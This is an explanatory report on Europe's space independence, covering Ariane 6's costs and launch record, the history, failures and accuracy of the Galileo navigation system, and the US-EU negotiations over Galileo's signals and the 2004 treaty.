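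ESA also moved an asteroid probe, Hera, and an Earth science satellite, EarthCARE, to Falcon 9. EarthCARE had been due to fly on Vega C, but ESA's inspector general advised against it after that rocket's failure. Switching was the opposite of racing, since ESA gave up some independence to avoid a risk.

Launching Galileo was more sensitive, because the system was built to reduce dependence on the United States and its satellites would have to be launched from there. The European Union needed a security agreement before it could send them. In 2023 the European Commission signed a €180 million contract with SpaceX, Schaefer reports. The discussions had covered up to four satellites, and if the contract covered all four, flying in pairs, each launch cost about €90 million, well above the list price. The first pair launched on 28 April 2024.

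SpaceX did not recover the first stage that day, because the two Galileo satellites were so heavy and their orbit so high that it had no fuel to spare for a landing. Galileo therefore flew on what was in effect an expendable rocket, the kind Europe had decided to build in 2014 and had not yet finished. Europe needed a rocket that was ready for this launch, and reuse would have made no difference.

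The Americans launched the Galileo satellites as agreed. Europe had built Ariane for fear that the United States would refuse to launch its satellites, and these launches count against that fear, though relations were friendlier then than they soon became. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, the social network owned by SpaceX's founder Elon Musk, €120 million. Musk attacked the European Union, and the US government imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had approved the Galileo launch contracts. Even so, ESA's acting head of space transport told Schaefer that the Union was planning more launches with SpaceX, while conceding that this was not ideal.

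### What Ariane 6 costs

In 2014 ESA's members agreed to spend about €4 billion developing Ariane 6, with France contributing half. By early 2019 CNES expected overruns of nearly €0.6 billion, partly because planners had underestimated the costs. The French budget minister warned that the overruns would use up money set aside for future technology, including reusable rockets.

The operating subsidy is €350 million a year, including an extra €210 million a year that ESA approved in late 2023. Some reports give €340 million, but European Spaceflight's figure of €350 million is better documented. The subsidy would be €35 million per launch at ten launches a year, or about €58 million at the six that Arianespace expects to complete in 2026. It is roughly 5% of what ESA's members committed to the agency for 2026 to 2028.

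A launch on Ariane costs up to three times as much as one with SpaceX, according to an estimate by the think tank Bruegel that Schaefer cites. This somewhat overstates SpaceX's advantage, because the larger version of Ariane 6 can carry about 11 tonnes towards geostationary orbit, while the Cour des comptes put Falcon 9's capacity at 5.5 tonnes. At $67 million per launch, Falcon 9 costs about $12,000 per kilogram on such a flight, close to the €12,000 per kilogram the manufacturers had hoped to reach with Ariane 6. They were therefore aiming for rough parity with SpaceX in their best market, provided they could fill the rocket, but the size of the subsidy suggests they missed that target.

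Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of this cost comes from dividing the work among countries, but the people closest to the programme agree that the effect is large. SpaceX builds on one site, while geographical return spreads Ariane over many. The armed forces minister complained that this added layers of contract management. She also wrote that once French firms had reached their quota, ESA could not use their expertise and paid to develop it again in other countries. She went further than the court by questioning the principle of geographical return itself, but it was too late to change the rules for Ariane 6.

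### Launches in 2025 and 2026

The Belfer Center counts successful orbital launches as follows.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43 | 104 | 179 |
| China | 53 | 66 | 91 |
| Russia | 16 | 19 | 17 |
| Europe | 15 | 3 | 7 |

Europe's total for 2021 almost certainly includes Soyuz launches that Arianespace sold, so the loss of that Russian rocket explains part of the later fall. Schaefer counts 193 American launches in 2025. Aviation Week includes Rocket Lab's flights from New Zealand in its American total, which probably explains most of the difference between the two counts. According to Payload, Europe's seven successful launches in 2025 were four by Ariane 6 and three by the Vega family.

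The gap has stayed wide in 2026. The United States made 121 of the year's first 226 launch attempts worldwide, according to Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics*. China made 70 launches in the first nine months, according to ChinaTechNews' *Commercial Space Sector in China Hits Record Launch Cadence* (2026). The article credits all 70 to the commercial sector, but they are more likely the national total, since ChinaTechNews' *China Prepares Massive Rocket Launch Surge as Commercial Space Sector Accelerates* (2026) counted 44 for the whole country by the end of June. Europe had made five Ariane 6 flights by early December, plus one flight by a private German rocket and any Vega C flights.

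Ariane 6 completed its tenth flight on 24 November 2026, and its sixth of the year is due on 17 December (Parsonson, *Arianespace Completes 10th Ariane 6 Flight With Next Expected on 17 December*, 2026). Before the tenth flight, a fault had to be fixed in a turbopump, which feeds fuel to an engine (Parsonson, *Arianespace Targets 23 Nov Ariane 6 Return Following Reported Turbopump Fix*, 2026). The goal is ten flights a year, but in mid-2025 Arianespace's chief executive would say only that the company would certainly reach that rate by 2029.

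Ariane 6 has enough work. Arianespace had 30 launches on order in mid-2025, 18 of them for Amazon's satellite internet network. The November 2026 flight was Amazon's fourth of the year, according to ESA's *Ariane 6 launches another set of Amazon Leo satellites to orbit* (2026), so one American company accounted for four of the first five Ariane 6 flights that year.

Europe's private rockets are much smaller than Ariane 6. On 5 September 2026 the German company Isar Aerospace reached orbit from Norway with its Spectrum rocket. Spectrum's first flight, the year before, had lasted 30 seconds. This time the rocket carried five very small satellites, according to Parsonson's *Isar Aerospace Completes First Successful Spectrum Flight* (2026). Spectrum can lift up to a tonne into low orbit, according to ESA's *Isar Aerospace gelingt erster Start in den Orbit aus Kontinentaleuropa* (2026). The smaller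 version of Ariane 6 can lift more than ten tonnes.

### Failure or insurance?

These numbers make it easy to argue that Ariane 6 failed. It arrived four years late, needs a subsidy it was supposed to make unnecessary, and throws away hardware that its main competitor lands and reuses. Europe also has to pay for a successor while still supporting the current rocket.

Ariane 6's defenders see it as insurance, which doesn't have to make money to be worth having, and losing Soyuz showed that the danger of relying on foreign rockets was real. Arianespace's chief executive said in 2025 that demand from European governments had grown since Donald Trump returned to the White House with Musk at his side. After Ariane 6 launched the spy satellite that March, the French research minister called the rocket "proof of our space sovereignty". France would have been reluctant to send that satellite to Florida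 for launch.

Ariane 6 was not ready when Europe lost access to Soyuz, however. Europe relied on Ariane 5 for the first sixteen months and then on SpaceX. Ariane 6 gave no protection until it flew, so the loss of Soyuz can't justify what Europe spent on it before then, except by showing why a European rocket was worth finishing.

The insurance argument has been much stronger since March 2025. If Europe had cancelled Ariane 6 during the delays, it would now depend on foreign companies to launch every large satellite, and mainly on one whose owner is openly quarrelling with the Commission. Ariane 6 has also benefited an American customer, Amazon. A Vulcan rocket carrying Amazon satellites failed in November 2026, and Ariane 6 was due to launch the next batch eight days later, according to *Amazon launching 1st batch of internet satellites since Vulcan Centaur failure* (Wall, 2026).

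European Spaceflight, which is otherwise scathing about the programme, argues that a slightly overpriced expendable rocket would have served its purpose if it had appeared in 2020. That seems right. The delay did more harm to Europe's independence than the decision against reuse, though that decision will probably do more harm in the long run.

### A customer that cannot leave

GRIP (2026), a Belgian research institute, asked in August why Ariane keeps receiving billions when its latest model has only partly followed changes in the market. Governments keep funding it largely because they have no other large European rocket. When Ariane loses money, they can either pay or give up independent launch, and they have always paid. They approved the larger subsidy for Ariane 6 before its first flight.

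Public support keeps Ariane flying, but it also weakens the incentive to improve the rocket. A purely commercial launch company that fell this far behind SpaceX would have to cut its costs or close. Ariane's makers feel some of that pressure because they also need commercial customers, and in 2019 they were cutting 2,300 jobs. But they know that governments will not let them fail. Governments also have factories to protect, and those factories would have less to build if each rocket could fly ten times. The Cour des comptes asked for public support to take some form other than covering losses, so that the industry would have a reason to become more competitive.

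SpaceX also had a dependable government customer, so having one can't alone be what holds Ariane back. The form of the contract matters. NASA paid SpaceX fixed prices for reaching agreed milestones. ESA still works mainly on what the Belfer Center calls cost-plus terms, under which the agency covers a contractor's costs and adds a fee. If a job priced at €100 million costs €120 million, the company covers the extra €20 million under a fixed-price contract, while the agency covers it under cost-plus.

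European governments have also been less loyal to Ariane than this account implies. The armed forces minister wrote in 2019 that only France, and probably Italy, consistently chose European rockets for their own satellites. Eumetsat, the European weather satellite organisation, moved a satellite from Ariane 6 to Falcon 9 and launched it in July 2025. Other officials were angry, but the satellite might still have been waiting on the ground if it had stayed with Ariane 6. Austria has booked SpaceX for its first military satellite. Europe has committed more firmly to Ariane's survival than to giving it launches, which is nearly the reverse of what NASA did for SpaceX.

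The Commission is preparing a rule that would favour European rockets. The Belfer Center considers such a rule defensible for a short time but no substitute for lower costs. The rule would also give Ariane's makers one more reason not to worry about SpaceX. For smaller rockets, ESA is trying a different approach, the European Launcher Challenge, which offers selected companies up to €169 million each. ESA picks the candidates and governments then choose which of them to support, so the money does not follow the usual rules on sharing out work. ESA's acting head of space transport says the agency no longer wants to own rockets, only to buy launches as a reliable early customer.

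For large satellites, though, Ariane 6 still has no European competitor. *European Crew Launch Capability Could Require Second Ariane 6 Launch Pad* (Parsonson, December 2026) describes a proposed €9 billion ESA programme to launch European astronauts by 2036. If ministers approve it, the programme could give Ariane 6 a second launch pad and another government customer that has no other European launcher to use.

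## Building Galileo, 1999 to 2026

Ariane's commercial customers helped pay for Europe's access to orbit. The European Commission hoped that airlines, shipping companies and motorists would help pay for a European navigation system, and its *Galileo* (1999) made the case for building one. Aircraft and ships would soon depend on satellite navigation for their safety, and Europe controlled neither of the existing systems. The Commission also feared that the United States might start charging for GPS once everyone relied on it, when an alternative would take years to build. It wanted European firms to have a share of a market it thought could be worth €40 billion by 2005. It had asked the United States about running a system jointly, but the Americans would not share control of GPS, mainly for military reasons.

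Hein represented Germany in the programme's study groups and later worked on Galileo at ESA, but he is critical of the official case in *Inside Galileo*. He thinks several of the justifications were misconceived or greatly exaggerated, and that the economic forecasts "owed more to political necessity than to rigorous analysis". He accepts two of Europe's motives as sound, which were to end the GPS monopoly and to supply an important new technology as well as use it.

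The Commission estimated that Galileo would cost between €2.2 billion and €2.95 billion up to 2008. It had identified possible sources for about €1.25 billion of public money, and hoped that users and private investors would provide much of the rest. One idea was a €20 levy on every satellite navigation receiver sold in the European Union. This would have raised €140 million to €205 million a year, the same range as the expected running costs, on implied sales of seven to ten million receivers. Governments never introduced it. Another idea was to give everyone a basic signal and sell a better one on a "Pay TV-like basis", as an official put it in Nextgov's *EU to launch homegrown satellite navigation system* (1999).

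By November 2000 the Commission had a firmer plan, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The Management of the Galileo Programme's Development and Validation Phase* (2009). Galileo would have 30 satellites, cost €3.3 billion, start commercial service in 2008 and need no further public subsidy from 2007. In March 2002, ministers agreed that private firms should pay at least two thirds of the cost of deploying the satellites, or roughly €1.4 billion.

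### A toll road beside a free motorway

The Commission planned to award a concession to companies that would finance, launch and run most of the satellites, and recover their money from users over about twenty years. Governments often build toll roads this way, but Galileo's operator would have had to compete with GPS, which was free to use.

It therefore needed customers who would pay for something GPS lacked, such as a guarantee of service or compensation when the signal failed. An industry source cited in Villafranca Izquierdo's *La gouvernance de Galileo, laboratoire de la politique spatiale européenne* (2021) said businesses showed very little enthusiasm. Governments might have paid for the Public Regulated Service, Galileo's encrypted signal for government users, but too few were interested for their payments to recover the investment.

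Satellite navigation makes a great deal of money, but mostly for companies that sell receivers and services. The European Commission's *Galileo at a Cross-Road* (2007) forecast worldwide revenue of €450 billion a year from 2025, but said the market for the operator broadcasting the signals looked uncertain. A phone maker can build Galileo into its products without paying the operator anything.

The bidders did not want to carry the risk that revenue would fall short. They also worried that the operator would have to answer for the performance of a system whose satellites ESA was designing, with new atomic clocks that nobody had tested in space. Finally, they worried that the operator might be liable if a bad signal contributed to an accident. The victims could be anywhere in the world and would have no contract with the operator, and no insurance or legal model existed for such claims.

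Investors had also become wary of satellites. They had lost more than $2.5 billion on satellite constellations around 2000, according to European Sources Online's *Galileo public-private partnership crashes to earth*. ESA's director-general, Jean-Jacques Dordain, joked that in a public-private partnership "each partner expects the other to pay the bill".

Two groups of companies were still competing for the concession in early 2005. They then proposed to merge, and the public side agreed, hoping for a better offer. The public side had never worked out what Galileo would cost if governments bought it directly, so after the merger it had no way to tell whether the companies' price was fair.

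The merged group expected the European Union to cover the risk of low revenue. The Commission estimated that continuing with the group would commit the public sector to €11–12 billion by 2030, including payments towards running costs, compared with €9–10 billion if governments bought all 30 satellites themselves and looked for a private operator afterwards. Private finance cost more because a government that guarantees a company's income ends up paying the interest on its loans and a return to its shareholders. This can be worthwhile if the company takes on risk in exchange, but these companies would not do so on terms the Commission considered reasonable. Ministers ended the talks on 8 June 2007 (European Commission, *Progressing Galileo*, 2007).

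Many people in the industry now regard the partnership as a fiasco. Villafranca Izquierdo also reports Florence Autret's more generous view that it was a clever way to start a programme governments would not have agreed to fund in full. By the time private money failed to appear, Galileo had gone too far to cancel easily. Some companies may have reasoned the same way, though other participants sincerely believed in the model. In 2007 the Commission did list the €2.5 billion already committed among its reasons for continuing, which is a poor argument because stopping would not have recovered the money. Its better argument was that Europe would otherwise be the only major economy without its own system.

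### What the auditors found

The partnership's failure can't explain everything that went wrong. Governments were paying for the development phase themselves, and by 2008 it was five years behind schedule and its estimated cost had risen from €1.1 billion to €2.1 billion.

The European Court of Auditors found that nobody had really been in charge. The Commission and ESA had set up the Galileo Joint Undertaking to supervise ESA's technical work. But ESA was also a founding member, with as many votes as the Commission on a board that could act only by consensus. In practice, ESA worked without supervision. Between 1999 and 2006 the Commission gave six different temporary bodies the job of managing the programme or helping to manage it.

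The budget had no explicit reserve, although space programmes typically need one of 10% to 40%. Security experts did not announce some of their requirements until 2004, when work on the design was well under way. The late requirements led to 1,000 change requests and about €120 million in extra costs.

National governments also delayed decisions in order to protect their own industries. In the second half of 2005 they argued about where to put Galileo's control centres and headquarters, and work stalled until a mediator found a compromise. The auditors put the cost of the dispute and its settlement at €103 million. Europe's leading space companies had formed a joint venture to act as the main contractor, which left ESA with no one else to hire. ESA complained that the venture chose subcontractors to satisfy "self-imposed industrial distribution constraints" instead of considering cost and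 speed.

Much the same problem had ruined the Europa rocket in the 1960s, and Europe solved it in a similar way. In December 2007 ESA took over as main contractor, as CNES had taken charge of Ariane. ESA expected the reorganisation to add more than €500 million to the cost. The Commission acknowledged the delays and overruns when the audit came out, according to *EU satnav project ill-conceived* (2009).

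After the partnership failed, the European Union decided to pay for all of Galileo. It took some of the money from unspent farm funds, an unusual transfer that needed a vote of the European Parliament, Villafranca Izquierdo writes. For the first time, the Commission owned a large piece of infrastructure.

| | Plan of 2000 | Revised plan of 2007 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first generation | €3.3 billion | €5.6 billion | €10.2 billion (2015 estimate) |
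| Public share | €1.8 billion | All | All |
| Development complete | 2005 | 2010 | Early 2014 |
| Thirtieth satellite launched | 2007 | 2012 | April 2024 |
| Service begins | 2008 | 2012 | December 2016 |

The €10.2 billion figure comes from France's Cour des comptes. It probably includes some years of operation, which the plan of 2000 counted separately at €220 million a year, so the overrun on construction alone is likely to be smaller than it appears in the table. Even so, Galileo cost about as much as GPS, which Nextgov's 1999 article put at more than $10 billion. The Commission had assumed that Europe could build its system much faster than the Americans and with far less public money. In 2007 it conceded that this "may have been optimistic".

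### Wrong orbits, failed clocks and a week without service

Europe had to start using Galileo's radio frequencies by June 2006 or lose its claim to them, which could have ended the programme. Europe was in a hurry but still paid for extra safety, so it was not racing. ESA ordered a second test satellite, for €41 million, in case the first failed. The first launched in December 2005 and worked.

The worst launch came on 22 August 2014. A Soyuz rocket was meant to put two satellites in a circular orbit about 23,200 kilometres up, but left them in an elongated one that came within 14,000 kilometres of the Earth. In the rocket's upper stage, a pipe carrying very cold helium ran next to a fuel line for the small thrusters that kept the stage pointing the right way. The fuel froze, and the stage fired in the wrong direction. Controllers later raised the low point of the orbit by about 3,500 kilometres,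 but the satellites never joined the regular constellation. Because their distance from the Earth kept changing, physicists used their clocks for a very precise test of Einstein's prediction that clocks run slower in stronger gravity.

Galileo began initial services on 15 December 2016 with 18 satellites in orbit. A month later, ESA disclosed that nine of the satellites' 72 atomic clocks had stopped working. Each satellite carries four clocks and needs only one, so the failures didn't affect users. But the companies that had refused to take responsibility for the design ten years earlier had been worried about this kind of problem.

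In July 2019 the whole system failed for about a week. The satellites kept transmitting, but the control centres on the ground could not produce reliable new predictions of their orbits and clocks, and old predictions soon become useless. The inquiry found that the system failed because staff had mishandled new equipment during an upgrade, a fault had disturbed the system's reference time, and the backup was not available. Having two control centres in different countries did not keep Galileo running. Most phone owners noticed nothing because their phones kept using GPS.

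The outage was a serious failure for a system meant to provide independence, because a country relying on Galileo after losing GPS would have had neither. But it came early in Galileo's service, before all the system's backups were in place, and nothing comparable has happened since.

Galileo has since added two services that GPS does not offer worldwide. One, available since January 2023, broadcasts corrections that let a suitable receiver find its position to within about 20 centimetres after several minutes. It grew out of the service that customers were supposed to pay for, and the Commission now provides it free.

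The other service, which started in July 2025, helps receivers detect forged signals. The format of civilian navigation signals is public, so anyone with the right transmitter can imitate a satellite and send a ship or a drone off course. Galileo satellites now broadcast their data with a short code computed from the data and a secret key. About 30 seconds later they broadcast the key, and the receiver uses it to check that the code matches the data. By then it is too late for a forger to use the key. This protects the data but not the signal's arrival time, so an attacker can still record a genuine signal and play it back with a delay.

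Two more satellites entered service in May and July 2026, according to ESA's *Two new Galileo satellites enter service* (2026). By then 34 had been launched, although a few no longer work or are in the wrong orbit. Four first-generation satellites were still on the ground, and ESA planned to launch two of them at the end of the year.

The second generation is also late. In 2021 the Commission awarded contracts worth €1.47 billion for 12 satellites and expected the first launches in 2024, but none had flown by July 2026. In October ESA ordered four more, according to SatNews' *ESA Orders Four Additional Galileo Second Generation Satellites From Airbus and Thales* (2026).

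### Accuracy

ESA calls Galileo the most precise satellite navigation system in the world, and measurements support this. Errors in the orbit and clock data that satellites broadcast throw off the measured distance to a Galileo satellite by around 20 centimetres on average, compared with around half a metre for GPS. Galileo has very stable clocks, and its ground stations update the satellites' data many times a day, while GPS satellites typically get an update once a day.

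Phone users will rarely notice the difference, because atmospheric delays and reflections off buildings can add several metres of error to either system. Galileo's advantage matters more to surveyors and others whose equipment can remove most of those errors.

Ordinary users gain more from having both systems. Suppose a pedestrian is in a narrow street where tall buildings hide most of the sky, and their phone can pick up only three GPS satellites and three Galileo satellites. A position fix from one system takes four satellites, so neither system can provide one alone. A fix using both takes five, because the small difference between the two systems' clocks is an extra unknown. The phone has six, so it can find its position.

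Extra satellites also help under an open sky, because measuring distances from many directions gives a more accurate position. If each distance is off by about 3 metres and the satellites' arrangement multiplies that by 1.5, the position is off by 4.5 metres. With satellites from a second system, the multiplier might fall to 1, and the error to 3 metres. The spare measurements also often let the receiver spot a faulty satellite, whose distance doesn't fit with the others. The Commission had promised much of this in 1999, when it argued that each system could act as a backup for the other.

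### Why the delay cost so little

Galileo has done well on most measures of an independence programme. Billions of devices use it, and it matches GPS and in some respects is better. But it started service more than eight years late, and for all that time the United States could have cut off Europe's access to GPS. It did not, so the delay did little harm, but nobody could have been sure of that in advance.

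Galileo gives Europe good but incomplete protection against losing satellite navigation. If the United States switched off or degraded civilian GPS, a European phone with Galileo could still find its position. But Galileo and GPS share some frequencies so that cheap receivers can use both, and an enemy jamming those frequencies would block both. Galileo's Public Regulated Service should be harder to disrupt. Hein writes that many European armed forces at first considered the service superfluous, because they could already use the American military signal through NATO. He adds that its encryption "is not watertight" but that recent wars have made an independent system plainly valuable. Europe also depended on Russia and later the United States to launch many of the Galileo satellites.

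In 2007 the Commission thought delay would be very expensive. It expected the Americans to deploy a new generation of satellites, GPS III, between 2013 and 2018 and to offer free services much like those Galileo wanted to sell. But the first GPS III satellite did not launch until December 2018, two years after Galileo started service. The new satellites are better than the old ones, but not by enough to make Galileo obsolete.

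Galileo could also gain users without taking them away from GPS. A phone can use several navigation systems at once, and adding Galileo to a chip that already handles GPS costs very little. Since 2022, new smartphones sold in the European Union have had to support Galileo. Satellite operators, by contrast, have to choose between Ariane and Falcon 9 for each launch, so a late or expensive rocket loses business. An AI model that arrived eight years late would not have Galileo's advantage, because few people would run it alongside a much stronger one.

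The delay destroyed the business plan. In 2007 the Commission still expected about €10 billion in revenue by 2030, but Galileo can have earned almost none of that because its main services are free. An earlier launch might not have saved the plan, though, because free GPS had made the revenue doubtful from the start.

### Was Galileo a waste?

Critics of Galileo usually objected that Europe could already use GPS for free. According to an American diplomatic cable from 2009, even Berry Smutny, then head of the German satellite company OHB-System, called Galileo "a stupid idea" that mainly served French interests. He denied saying it, but the company removed him after the cable leaked in 2011. OHB went on to build most of Galileo's satellites.

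Critics could also point to EGNOS, a cheaper alternative on which Europe had spent about €700 million. The network broadcasts corrections that improve GPS accuracy to better than 5 metres over Europe. If accuracy had been the only aim, EGNOS would have provided much of what Galileo offers for a small part of the price. But EGNOS, like the earlier radio beacons, is useless without GPS.

Galileo's defenders usually answer by pointing to how many people use it. ESA counts more than five billion smartphone users. This is less impressive than it sounds, since most of them never chose Galileo and would still know roughly where they were without it. A fairer test is how much worse off they would be with only the other systems, and on an ordinary day the answer is probably not much. Hein quotes an American colleague who thanked Europe for Galileo because it was "the best investment in GPS", meaning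 that competition had led the United States to improve its own system. If that's right, some of the benefit has gone to people who never use Galileo, though it is hard to know how far GPS would have improved anyway.

The stronger argument for Galileo is resilience. Its outage in 2019 showed that a navigation system can fail without any hostile act, and that users with a second system barely notice. Phones can now also use Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. This weakens the case for Galileo in everyday use, but much less so in a crisis, because a European government that had lost GPS would not want its power grids and emergency services to depend on Moscow or Beijing.

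Villafranca Izquierdo puts total spending from 1994 to 2020 at about €13 billion. That is roughly €500 million a year, or a little over one euro per person in the European Union. The budget for Galileo and EGNOS from 2021 to 2027 is €9 billion, or nearly three euros per person a year. These sums seem reasonable as insurance for something that transport, banking and the emergency services use every day.

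## The dispute with the United States over Galileo's signals

Before Galileo had any satellites in orbit, the US Defense Department concluded that its signals could hamper American forces. The dispute was over a crowded part of the radio spectrum around 1,575 megahertz (MHz), where GPS broadcasts its main civilian signal. The United States was preparing to add the M-code, a new encrypted military signal, in that part of the spectrum. Europe wanted to use it for several Galileo signals, including the Public Regulated Service, its own encrypted signal for governments.

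Navigation signals can share frequencies with fairly little interference because each carries its own code, which receivers use to pick it out. Hein, Godet and colleagues (2002), in *Status of Galileo Frequency and Signal Design*, calculated that Galileo's planned open signal would reduce the civilian GPS signal's strength relative to noise by at most 0.2 decibels, or a little under 5%.

Jamming was a bigger problem. In a war, American forces expected to jam civilian satellite navigation around the battlefield to deny it to the enemy, while still using the M-code themselves. But a jammer drowns out everything on a frequency. If Galileo's encrypted signal overlapped the M-code and an enemy obtained receivers for it, the Americans could not jam that signal without also jamming their own.

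Some Americans suspected that Europe had arranged the overlap on purpose, according to *Galileo and GPS* (Lewis 2004), an analysis written as the talks were ending. Hein, who worked on the signals for Germany, attributes it to a shortage of free spectrum. The free gaps were only 4 MHz wide, and because accuracy improves with bandwidth, a signal squeezed into one of them could not have matched the accuracy of GPS. Galileo therefore had to partly overlap other signals.

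### How a signal spreads across the band

A satellite flips its radio wave back and forth in the pattern of a rapid code, which spreads the signal's power over a range of frequencies. A faster code spreads the power more widely. Most of the power of the older civilian GPS signal is in a single peak within about 1 MHz of the centre frequency.

Designers can also multiply the signal by a regular square wave, which moves the power out of the middle of the band and into two humps, one on each side. Engineers call this a binary offset carrier, or BOC, and describe it with two numbers, both in units of 1.023 MHz. The first is the distance of each hump from the centre, and the second is how far each hump spreads either way. The M-code is BOC(10,5), so its humps lie about 10 MHz above and below the centre and spread about 5 MHz either way, which leaves the middle of the band for civilian signals.

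If Europe had also chosen 10 and 5 for its encrypted signal in this band, as it planned to do in another, the signal's humps would have coincided exactly with those of the M-code. A jammer aimed at one signal would then have covered all of the other. In September 2002 the designers had not yet fixed the numbers, but they used 14 and 2 in their calculations. Those values would have put about three quarters of the width of each Galileo hump inside an M-code hump.

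The table shows how the main humps compare, in MHz from the centre of the band.

| Signal | Middle of each hump | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian GPS signal | 0 | 0 to 1.0 |
| GPS M-code, BOC(10,5) | 10.2 | 5.1 to 15.3 |
| Public Regulated Service, 2002 calculations, BOC(14,2) | 14.3 | 12.3 to 16.4 |
| Public Regulated Service, as agreed, BOC(15,2.5) | 15.3 | 12.8 to 17.9 |
| Galileo open signal, 2002 plan, BOC(2,2) | 2.0 | 0 to 4.1 |
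| Galileo open signal, Europe's choice in early 2004, BOC(1.5,1.5) | 1.5 | 0 to 3.1 |
| Galileo open signal, as agreed, BOC(1,1) | 1.0 | 0 to 2.0 |

Signals and jamming both extend beyond these limits, so jamming one signal can disturb another if the gap between them is too narrow. The Americans argued that even jamming BOC(1.5,1.5) would disturb the M-code, according to CORDIS's *EU and US fail to agree on interoperability of satellite navigation systems*. BOC(1,1) widens the gap to the M-code from about 2 MHz to 3 MHz.

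### The Wolfowitz letter

On 1 December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy secretary of defense, wrote to the European Union's defence ministers about the overlap. He warned that it would endanger NATO operations by making it harder to keep GPS available in a conflict while denying satellite navigation to an enemy. He asked the ministers whether the Union meant to build "military features" into Galileo. He also wanted them to pass on his concerns to their transport colleagues, who were due to decide on Galileo's funding on 7 December, according to AFP's *US Warns EU Above Galileo's Possible Military Conflicts* (2001). The transport ministers failed to agree that day, and a summit soon afterwards put off the decision until March.

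Later accounts tend to make Wolfowitz's letter sound blunter than it was. Lewis writes that Wolfowitz reportedly gave the overlap as a reason not to proceed with Galileo. In the passages AFP quoted, Wolfowitz asked Europe only to keep Galileo out of the M-code's frequencies, and wrote that "acceptable solutions can be found".

The wider American campaign went further, pressing Europe to abandon the project as expensive and unnecessary, according to Times Higher Education's *Green light for Galileo draws cautious American reaction* (2002). Lewis explains that Americans thought there was no chance they would switch off GPS over Europe, so they did not believe Europe's stated motive. They suspected that Europe really wanted a commercial advantage or some control over American military operations. They would also have preferred Europe to spend the money on its armed forces, whose weakness had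 surprised them in the Kosovo war.

The letter became public on 18 December, when the Spanish newspaper El País reported it. Loyola de Palacio, the European commissioner for transport, complained that day of American pressure, which she said had grown since the attacks of 11 September. In a speech the same day at the fortieth anniversary of CNES, the French president, Jacques Chirac, complained that the United States spent six times as much public money on space as Europe did, and warned that Europe could become a "vassal" of the United States. Agence Europe (2001) and Dombey (2001) show that this warning was about space spending in general. Lewis instead reports it as a remark about what would happen if Europe did not fund Galileo. Chirac did call Galileo strategically important in the same speech.

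### Did the pressure backfire?

On 26 March 2002 the transport ministers unanimously released €450 million for Galileo's development. The discussion took only fifteen minutes after more than a year of deadlock, according to Agence Europe's *Galileo agreement, release of EUR 450 million funding package* (2002).

American pressure can't explain most of the delay. Disputes over money and management had held up the decision three times since December 2000, as Mackenzie reported in Flight International. Wolfowitz's letter could have contributed only to the last postponement. The ministers' failure to agree on 7 December is weak evidence that it did, since they had also failed to agree before he sent it.

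Lewis thinks the letter may have backfired. The Pentagon strongly influences American decisions about civilian technology, and it wrongly assumed that European defence ministries had the same influence at home. France's did, but most did not, and press reports at the time suggested that Europeans found the approach heavy-handed. The unanimous vote less than four months later fits this account, but it also fits a simpler one, in which governments had finally settled who would pay and who would be in charge. The pressure probably had little effect on the date of the decision but gave Galileo's supporters a better argument, because they could now cite something the United States was doing as well as warn about what it might do one day.

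Galileo affected American policy before Europe had agreed to pay for it. Lewis writes that the White House stopped degrading civilian GPS signals in May 2000, years ahead of its own deadline, partly because it feared the practice gave other countries a reason to build their own systems.

### What each side gave up

American officials first argued that a modernised GPS would make Galileo unnecessary, then that Galileo should be a subordinate part of GPS. Lewis writes that in 2003 they recognised they could not stop Europe if it was determined to go ahead, and began working to make the two systems compatible.

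The negotiators settled the encrypted signal first. Meeting in The Hague in November 2003, they found a design for the Public Regulated Service that both sides could accept, according to the *Joint Statement between the European Commission (EC) and the United States* (2003). Europe put the middle of each hump 15.3 MHz from the centre, exactly where the M-code's hump fades out. The edges still overlap, but the strongest part of one signal no longer lies on a strong part of the other. Hein, looking back in 2026, describes this design, BOC(15,2.5), as a part of the open service that Europe gave up, but the treaty keeps it and assigns it to the encrypted service.

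Agreement on the open signal took longer because Europe worried that BOC(1,1) would be less accurate than its own choice. Europe accepted BOC(1,1) in February 2004. In return, the Americans dropped their demand to veto future Galileo signals, according to Carstens's *EU and US reach agreement over Galileo satellite* (2004). The United States also promised to use BOC(1,1) for its own next civilian signal. Lewis calls this the adoption of a European signal structure as the world standard, which is generous to Europe, since BOC(1,1) was the American proposal.

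The two sides signed the treaty on 26 June 2004 at a summit in Ireland. It let Europe keep an independent system with its own encrypted signal in the contested band, while the United States could still jam Galileo locally without losing the M-code.

The *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of Galileo and GPS* (EUR-Lex, 2011) bars both sides from unduly disrupting civilian signals, except locally in areas of military operations. It also lets each side restrict access to its own open service for national security. These final terms do not support a Commission spokesman's statement to Carstens that the Americans had also conceded "they cannot decide to jam our system". The treaty therefore did not remove the risk of being denied signals that had led Europe to build Galileo.

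### The duty to consult

If either side wants to change its signals in this band, it must notify the other through diplomatic channels. The other side then has three months to object, and only on the grounds of national security or radio interference. An objection cannot block the change by itself, but it requires the two sides to check the new signal against criteria they have already agreed. The treaty's annex lists the M-code, so the United States also agreed to consult Europe before changing the structure of its own military signal.

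The security criteria are in three classified documents, which only the United States and European countries that had military secrecy agreements with it could consult in full. Commission officials with the right security clearance at first got "oral and visual access" to one of the three, to help them comply with the treaty.

The treaty also deals with trade. The Americans had feared that Europe would make Galileo compulsory if the private operator ran short of money. Each side must now consult the other before setting standards for civilian satellite navigation or making any system compulsory. Neither may discriminate against the other's manufacturers, including when it licenses the information they need to build receivers for encrypted civilian services.

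The treaty provides only consultation for settling disputes, apart from the usual route through the World Trade Organization, and either side can leave with a year's notice. According to Treaty Database's *Agreement on the promotion, provision and use of GALILEO and GPS*, it came into force only on 12 December 2011, after three years of provisional application. Europe had launched its first satellites by then, so both sides had spent years designing their systems to fit the treaty before it bound them. The first term was ten years, followed by five-year extensions. If they extended it on schedule in 2021, the current term ends on 12 December 2026 and renews automatically unless one side has given three months' notice.

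### The common civilian signal

Europe had accepted BOC(1,1) reluctantly, and its negotiators secured a clause committing both sides to improve it. Hein and his colleagues wrote a program that tested mixtures of two, three and four BOC signals. After running for more than a day, it selected a combination of BOC(1,1) and BOC(6,1), in which the second component gets one eleventh of the power (Ávila Rodríguez, 2011, *Galileo Signal Plan*). By Hein's figures, the mixture cuts a receiver's tracking error from about 10 centimetres to 6, so Europe recovered much of the accuracy it had feared losing.

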